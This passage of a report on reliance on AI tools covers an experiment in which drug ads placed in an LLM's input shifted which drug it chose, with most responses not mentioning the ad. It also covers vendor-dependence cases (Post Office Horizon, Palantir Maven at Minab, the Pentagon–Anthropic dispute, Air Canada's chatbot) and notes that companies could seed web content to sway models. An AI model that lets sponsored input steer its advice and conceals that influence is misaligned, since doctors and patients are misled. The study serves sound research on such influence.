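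Across 258,559 responses, showing the models an ad increased how often they chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. In four combinations of model and case, the rate went from 0% to 100%. Two of these involved dapagliflozin, a heart failure drug.

| Developer | Effect of the ad on choosing the advertised drug |
|---|---|
| Google (three Gemini models) | More than 20 points for each |
| OpenAI | 3 to 18 points, depending on the model |
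| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) | No clear effect |

The ads mostly changed which drug the models chose from several clinically appropriate options. They did not clearly make the models recommend unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. A benchmark that marks any appropriate drug as correct would give a model the same score with and without the ad, even if the ad completely changed which drug the model chose.

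When models explained their choice freely, only 29.9% of responses mentioned the ad, ranging from 5% for GPT-4.1 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.6. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, compared with 19.4% for other responses. The models' stated confidence did not change. A doctor reading such an answer would see a reasonable drug and reasonable arguments for it, with little warning that the manufacturer wrote some of them.

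The experiment did not cover OpenEvidence or any other specialised medical tool, and it put the ad in the text that the model read. OpenEvidence shows ads to the doctor. The result would apply to OpenEvidence only if its model also read the ads, and nothing suggests that it does. The experiment also used a single ad and a single question per conversation, and no doctors or patients acted on the answers. (Accounts of its own funding conflict. Shryock reports that US government grants partly supported it, while Jeannot reports that it had no funding.)

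Models can also favour a brand when nobody has advertised it. *AIモデルによる薬剤推奨は特定製品に集中* (2026), an announcement from the Japan Science and Technology Agency, describes an analysis of about 880,000 drug recommendations from five models. Several products were available for each combination of disease and active ingredient, but on average a single product received 97.5% of the first choices. The models also tended to recommend brand-name drugs over generics, which could raise costs.

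This makes a sponsor's influence harder to detect from a tool's recommendations alone. If an assistant recommended the same brand for nearly every patient, a hospital might suspect a payment when the model had only learned to favor the most familiar name. Omar's design avoids this problem by comparing the same model's answers with and without the ad. A vendor could easily run that test on its own product, but an outsider usually couldn't, because it requires control over the model's input.

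Jeannot, a Swiss doctor, suggests a simpler precaution for colleagues. When several treatments are suitable, they can ask the AI for the alternatives and why it recommends one over the others, and be suspicious if it gives no clinical reason. This is sensible, but in Omar's experiment the ad often supplied the models with clinical reasons to give.

### Whether free access is worth the risk

The case for tolerating the ads is that they pay for a useful tool that some doctors might not otherwise have. OpenEvidence is free to any doctor whose credentials the government has verified, including those in small rural practices with no specialist on site. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, who considers himself an AI sceptic, told The New York Times that he now uses it as "a consultant, a thought partner".

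A rough calculation suggests that a free assistant could correct far more of a doctor's answers than its ads would change. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, AI advice raised physicians' accuracy by 11.8 percentage points. A doctor who gained as much from a free assistant would answer 118 more of every 1,000 questions correctly. Suppose that ads appear on 5% of her questions and, in the worst case, sway the assistant as much as they swayed the average model in Omar's experiment. About six of the 1,000 recommendations would then change, mostly from one acceptable drug to another.

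But the 118 extra right answers count in favour of advertising only if the doctor would otherwise have no assistant. If her hospital could buy an equally good one without ads, she would get the same benefit without the six changed recommendations. So the argument for advertising is much stronger for a rural practice with little money than for a large hospital system.

The average also doesn't show which decisions an advertiser would pay to change. Practice Fusion's estimates implied that each additional patient on extended-release opioids would be worth $3,000 to $4,000 to the drug company, so the alert could pay for itself by changing a few hundred prescriptions. Some of those patients might have become addicted. Six changed recommendations in 1,000 would matter much more if they concerned opioids than if they concerned two similar blood-pressure pills.

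Crossman, Weng and colleagues (2026), doctors in Australia, accept in their commentary *Advertising and large language models* that advertising can have a place in medicine. They worry mainly that people may mistake a commercially influenced suggestion for a neutral summary, because a chatbot gives one fluent answer where a search engine would show several sources to compare. They write mostly about patients, who might arrive at an appointment already wanting a particular brand.

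They also point out that a company could influence a model without buying an ad, by filling the internet with favourable articles and reviews that models would then learn from or retrieve. Paying for a tool without ads would not protect a doctor from this, whereas with an ad she can at least see that a company wants to sell her something.

### Why doctors use it anyway

Clinicians in several studies said they preferred tools from universities and hospitals to tools from companies. Yet most US doctors use a chatbot from a company that is valued at $12 billion and depends on drug advertising for revenue. Several explanations are possible, some better supported than others.

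Some doctors may not know how the tool makes money. That was probably common with Practice Fusion's alert, which carried no brand. It is less likely with OpenEvidence, whose ads are on the screen, though a doctor who sees one every 20 questions might not think of them as the company's main income. People in the chatbot advertising experiments often overlooked even labelled promotions. But those people were not doctors, and an ad beside an answer is easier to notice than one inside it.

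Doctors may also believe that advertising influences their colleagues but not themselves. This would explain why they accept the ads so calmly, but there is no direct evidence that doctors who use AI tools believe it. None of the doctors quoted in The New York Times discusses whether an ad has ever affected a prescription. Researchers could test the idea by asking doctors how much the ads influence them and, separately, their colleagues, then comparing both answers with what the doctors prescribe.

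There is better evidence that citations reassure users. Long was won over partly because OpenEvidence bases its answers on peer-reviewed research. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician whom Spichak interviewed, says he gets better answers from it than from general models, in part because it gives references.

Most of the doctors NBC interviewed said they opened the citations only when an answer surprised them. This saves time and probably catches some serious errors, but it is a poor way to catch commercial influence. If an ad moved a recommendation from one standard drug to another, the answer would not surprise the doctor, so she would have no reason to check it. Even if she did, the cited trial might support the drug without showing whether a cheaper one works as well. The physicians in Chanda's study were also worse at telling right advice from wrong when they thought a source supported it.

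Convenience has the strongest evidence behind it. Doctors can download and use OpenEvidence for free without asking their hospital's technology department, and it answers within seconds. "We treated physicians like consumers," its founder, Daniel Nadler, told The New York Times. At Mount Sinai, the New York health system where Omar works, a third of the 9,000 doctors were already using it regularly before executives found out in a meeting with the company. Mount Sinai has since added a link to OpenEvidence in its patient records.

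Convenience explains why doctors use OpenEvidence, but not how much they trust it or how often they follow its advice. Selanikio says it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation for every patient. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre in Boston, uses it for simple facts such as a drug dose and uses a general model for difficult cases.

Some doctors may have reasonably judged that the funding hardly matters for the questions they ask. An advertiser gains little from a wrong answer about the dose of a generic antibiotic. It could gain much more when a doctor asks which of four anticoagulants to prescribe, so a doctor who asks the chatbot both questions should be more careful with the second. It is unclear from the interviews whether doctors make this distinction.

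## Dependence and responsibility between vendors and user organisations

Most doctors who use OpenEvidence chose it themselves and can stop whenever they like. A doctor whose hospital has built an alert into its patient records has much less choice, and the hospital may also have little choice once it has signed a long contract. These constraints can change how much people rely on a system even if nobody thinks about the vendor's motives.

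### Five features of the relationship

Five questions cover most of the relationship between a vendor and the people who depend on its product. The table shows how the answers could raise or lower a doctor's reliance on the anticoagulant alert.

| Feature | Could raise reliance | Could lower reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who can inspect the system? | The hospital tests the alert on its own records and finds the doses reliable | Nobody at the hospital can examine it, so doctors reject any dose that surprises them |
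| Who can change it? | The hospital turns off useless alerts, and doctors pay more attention to the rest | The vendor updates the model overnight, and experience with the old version no longer applies |
| Who can leave? | The hospital has no alternative, so doctors keep using the alert whatever they think of it | The vendor could withdraw the alert, so the hospital has doctors practise without it |
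| Who hears about errors? | Reports go only to the vendor, so doctors assume the alert is nearly always right | Doctors hear about errors across the whole hospital |
| Who pays for errors? | The vendor covers any claim, so following feels safe | The doctor pays, so she rejects doses she couldn't defend |

Being unable to leave produces the "trust-like" behaviour that Hallowell's interviewees described, and it can also worry governments. According to Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026), a Palantir executive said in October 2026 that neither the company nor the US government could switch off the military software that Palantir supplies to NATO. France and Germany had opted out of that system, and France built its own.

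Inspection is of little use if the vendor controls what the buyer sees. Blanchard and colleagues cite a US Federal Trade Commission case against Evolv Technologies, whose AI security scanner failed to detect handguns. The company had removed negative findings from a report it commissioned, so a customer who read it would have trusted the scanner more than the evidence justified.

Most of these effects make doctors more or less likely to follow an alert regardless of whether it is correct. Inspection and error reports are the most likely to help doctors tell correct alerts from incorrect ones, because doctors can learn from them which outputs to doubt. These features also affect beliefs about motives, since a vendor that refuses an inspection appears to have something to hide. An experiment would have to vary the features and the perceived motives separately to distinguish their effects.

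### Adopting a system and following an output

An organisation decides whether to adopt a system, and its staff decide whether to follow each output. For example, a hospital committee decides once whether to adopt an alert for all patients, after weeks of reviewing contracts and test results, while a doctor decides in seconds whether to follow the alert for one patient.

An organisation can be right to adopt a tool even if a user is wrong to rely on a particular output, and vice versa. A hospital may sensibly adopt a tool that is right 95% of the time, but a doctor may still harm a patient by accepting an incorrect output. Or a hospital may buy a poor tool that its doctors learn to ignore. Organisations also adopt products for reasons unrelated to the outputs that later matter. For example, Practice Fusion's customers wanted free record software, which came with an opioid alert.

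Beliefs about a vendor probably matter more when an organisation is deciding whether to adopt a system than when a doctor uses it. The committee making that decision has time to ask who the vendor is and can refuse to sign. By the time a doctor sees an output, her employer has already accepted the vendor.

### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office accepted assurances about its supplier's software over reports from the people using it, with terrible results. The software, Horizon, was an accounting system, not AI. It recorded sales at each branch and calculated how much cash should be there. If the branch had less, the sub-postmaster who ran it usually had to make up the difference.

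The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of the supplier, Fujitsu, had already discovered faults in the Horizon system when its roll-out began in about September 1999. Bugs in both the original version and its 2010 replacement produced false gains and losses. The inquiry's chair was satisfied that a number of employees at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew this.

Sub-postmasters complained that the figures were false. *No ordinary scandal* (2025) quotes the inquiry as saying that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that its data was accurate. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters over Horizon shortfalls from 2000 to 2015. The scandal affected more than 10,000 people, and at least 13 may have taken their own lives.

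| Feature | Sub-postmaster | Post Office | Fujitsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | The branch's own figures | Every branch's figures, and technical data it requested | The code and technical records |
| Change | Nothing | Could ask for repairs | The software |
| Leave | Only by giving up the branch | Could in principle, but still used a version of Horizon in 2025 | When its contract ended |
| Hear about errors | Those in one branch | Complaints from many branches | Complaints passed on, and its own staff's discoveries |
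| Pay | Made up false shortfalls; some went to prison | At first nothing; later compensation, with public money | Still discussing its contribution in July 2025 |

The last row may explain a good deal. When Horizon showed a false shortfall, the Post Office collected the money from the sub-postmaster, so for years such errors cost it nothing and it had little financial reason to look for them. The public bore the costs much later. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* puts the compensation paid by June 2026 at about £1.6 billion. Fujitsu (2025) has apologised for its role in the sub-postmasters' suffering.

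The Post Office decided to adopt Horizon, and separately decided to treat particular shortfalls as proof of theft or false accounting. Even very reliable software could not have justified treating a shortfall as proof. Suppose a system gives correct balances at 99.8% of 10,000 branches in a given year, and staff steal from 0.1% of the branches. If we ignore clerical mistakes, the system would report about 20 false shortfalls and 10 real ones. If the Post Office treated every shortfall as proof, two thirds of the people it accused would be innocent.

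English law made the problem worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's recommendation, and courts fell back on a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A sub-postmaster who wanted to challenge Horizon therefore needed evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu held much of it. The presumption was still in force in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether to change it in criminal cases.

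Excessive trust in a vendor is too simple an explanation for this case, because if some Post Office staff knew about the bugs, the organisation was at least partly defending its own position. The inquiry has not yet published its findings on who knew what. Its chair said in July 2026 that the five remaining volumes were unfinished.

Two problems from the accounting case apply directly to AI. Users have to answer for outputs when they can't examine how the system produced them, and organisations can easily dismiss complaints one at a time when they should be counting them. Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Whether a shortfall exists is a matter of fact that an investigator with the right records can often settle, but there may be no definite answer to which of two anticoagulants was better for a patient. People may also be readier to believe that an AI has made a mistake than that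 an accounting system has miscalculated.

### The Minab school strike

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved. The US military was planning its strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, and suggests which unit should attack a target and how.

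Accounts of what went wrong in the Minab school strike conflict. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. But in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blamed people working from old information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, in a note that went unseen because the military's systems weren't connected.

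Palantir denies that its software was to blame and said in September that there was no evidence of this, according to Outlook India. In October, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, rejected the idea of "AI picking the targets" and described targeting as a process (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final decision.

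Even if Sankar and Petraeus are both right, over-reliance could still have contributed, since it always involves a human decision. Showing that it did would require evidence that Maven put the school forward as a target, and that the people who approved the strike had the information and the time to see the mistake. The evidence on whether they had the information is mixed. The 2019 note apparently never reached them, but Semafor reports that public information and satellite images, which showed new walls and a separate entrance, could have revealed the school.

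Sankar's own figures on planning time are worrying. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. If the 50 people worked ten eight-hour days, they spent an average of four hours on each strike. One person working for four hours has about 14 seconds for each. Others may also review the targets, so this does not measure how long anyone spent checking the school. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators' time for review is "exceedingly small", and in the pathology experiment described earlier, a time limit made experts rely more on AI.

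The Minab case is therefore mainly relevant to how people follow individual outputs, but it is not yet a proven case of over-reliance. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) had described a reported plan to withhold them until after the 3 November elections.

Even full findings on Minab would not show how often officers follow Maven's right and wrong recommendations. Nobody can calculate that without records of which strikes used AI. When journalists asked about an earlier strike, the US military said it had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The vendors may know no more than the military. Palantir had built Anthropic's model Claude into Maven, yet Anthropic's chief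 executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab, The Next Web reported.

Despite the strike, the Pentagon committed itself further to Maven in March by making it a formal "program of record", which gives the software long-term status, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, suggested to O'Connor that buyers could make better use of their position. He said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them", and that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

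### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

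On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the wider terms, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and on 6 March his department ordered Claude removed within 180 days. These dates come from the appeals court's opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

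Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one of the designations unlawful. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

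The dispute is about adoption. The department objected to a vendor setting limits on its use of the product, and the courts had to consider whether it could lawfully exclude that vendor. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports an Anthropic lawyer's argument that a dissatisfied customer could simply not buy the model. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that officers became more sceptical of Claude's individual outputs. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) reports that the military used Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification in the first strikes on Iran, hours after President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it. An organisation's leaders can therefore be in dispute with a vendor while its staff continue to rely on the vendor's product.

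Part of the reason was that leaving takes time. Olson wrote in March that the military would need months to remove Claude from its systems. By October, according to Sankar, it had switched to models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and others with no operational impact. If so, the Pentagon depended much less on Anthropic than it had seemed to in March. But Sankar's company sells the platform on which customers switch between models, and he credits its commercial growth to that ability, so his claim deserves less trust, as does any advice that favours the adviser. Changing models could also make some outputs worse without anyone noticing, especially if the military can't tell which strikes used AI.

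### Air Canada's chatbot

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow this, and the airline refused his claim.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for a wrong answer from its chatbot. Blanchard and colleagues report that the tribunal did so even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site, and that it rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. The airline had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the sum was small, but the reasoning fits the five features well. Air Canada could test the chatbot,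 correct it and collect complaints about it, while Moffatt could only read its answer.

Moffatt acted on a single chatbot answer. Reliance researchers would define this as over-reliance, because he could have checked the policy page and rejected the answer. The tribunal, however, saw no reason why he should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. A court may therefore find a person's reliance reasonable even when an experimenter would record it as a mistake.

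### Whether liability changes reliance

None of the reliance experiments discussed so far told participants who would be legally liable for an error, so the effect of liability has to be inferred from theory and indirect evidence.

Suppose a doctor cares only about blame. Following an alert that turns out to be wrong costs her F, and rejecting one that turns out to be right costs her R. If *p* is the chance that the alert is right, she does better to follow it when:

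> p > F ÷ (F + R)

If a clinician faces equal blame for following a wrong alert and rejecting a right one, she follows any alert that is more likely right than wrong. If she faces three times as much legal blame for following a wrong alert as for rejecting a right one, she needs to be 75% sure the alert is right. If her hospital promises to defend anyone who followed the alert, so that following a wrong one harms her only a third as much as rejecting a right one, she needs to be only 25% sure.

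Moving this threshold changes how often she follows alerts, but not how well she can tell which are right. Liability could improve that judgement only by giving her a reason to check alerts, and it doesn't give her more time to check them. If the vendor or the hospital pays for every error, she no longer has a financial reason to check. Making the hospital liable might still help, since the hospital can test the tool and has more time than she does.

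Research on mock jurors suggests that the law may encourage doctors to follow AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had 2,000 American adults judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice more leniently than those who rejected it. The experiment did not test whether expecting blame changes what doctors do.

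Being answerable to someone can make people more careful, as small sums of money did in the film-question experiments. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants who were accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors caused by depending on an automated aid. These participants had to justify themselves to an experimenter, which is much less serious than facing a lawsuit.

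Some evidence from real work comes from law, where courts have punished lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI invented. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts treat these as failures of professional verification and don't accept the tool's error as an excuse. Even so, a public database had catalogued 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings worldwide by May 2026, though not all of them involved lawyers. The threat of punishment evidently doesn't stop everyone from filing invented citations, but we can't tell from the database how many lawyers checked their citations because of it.
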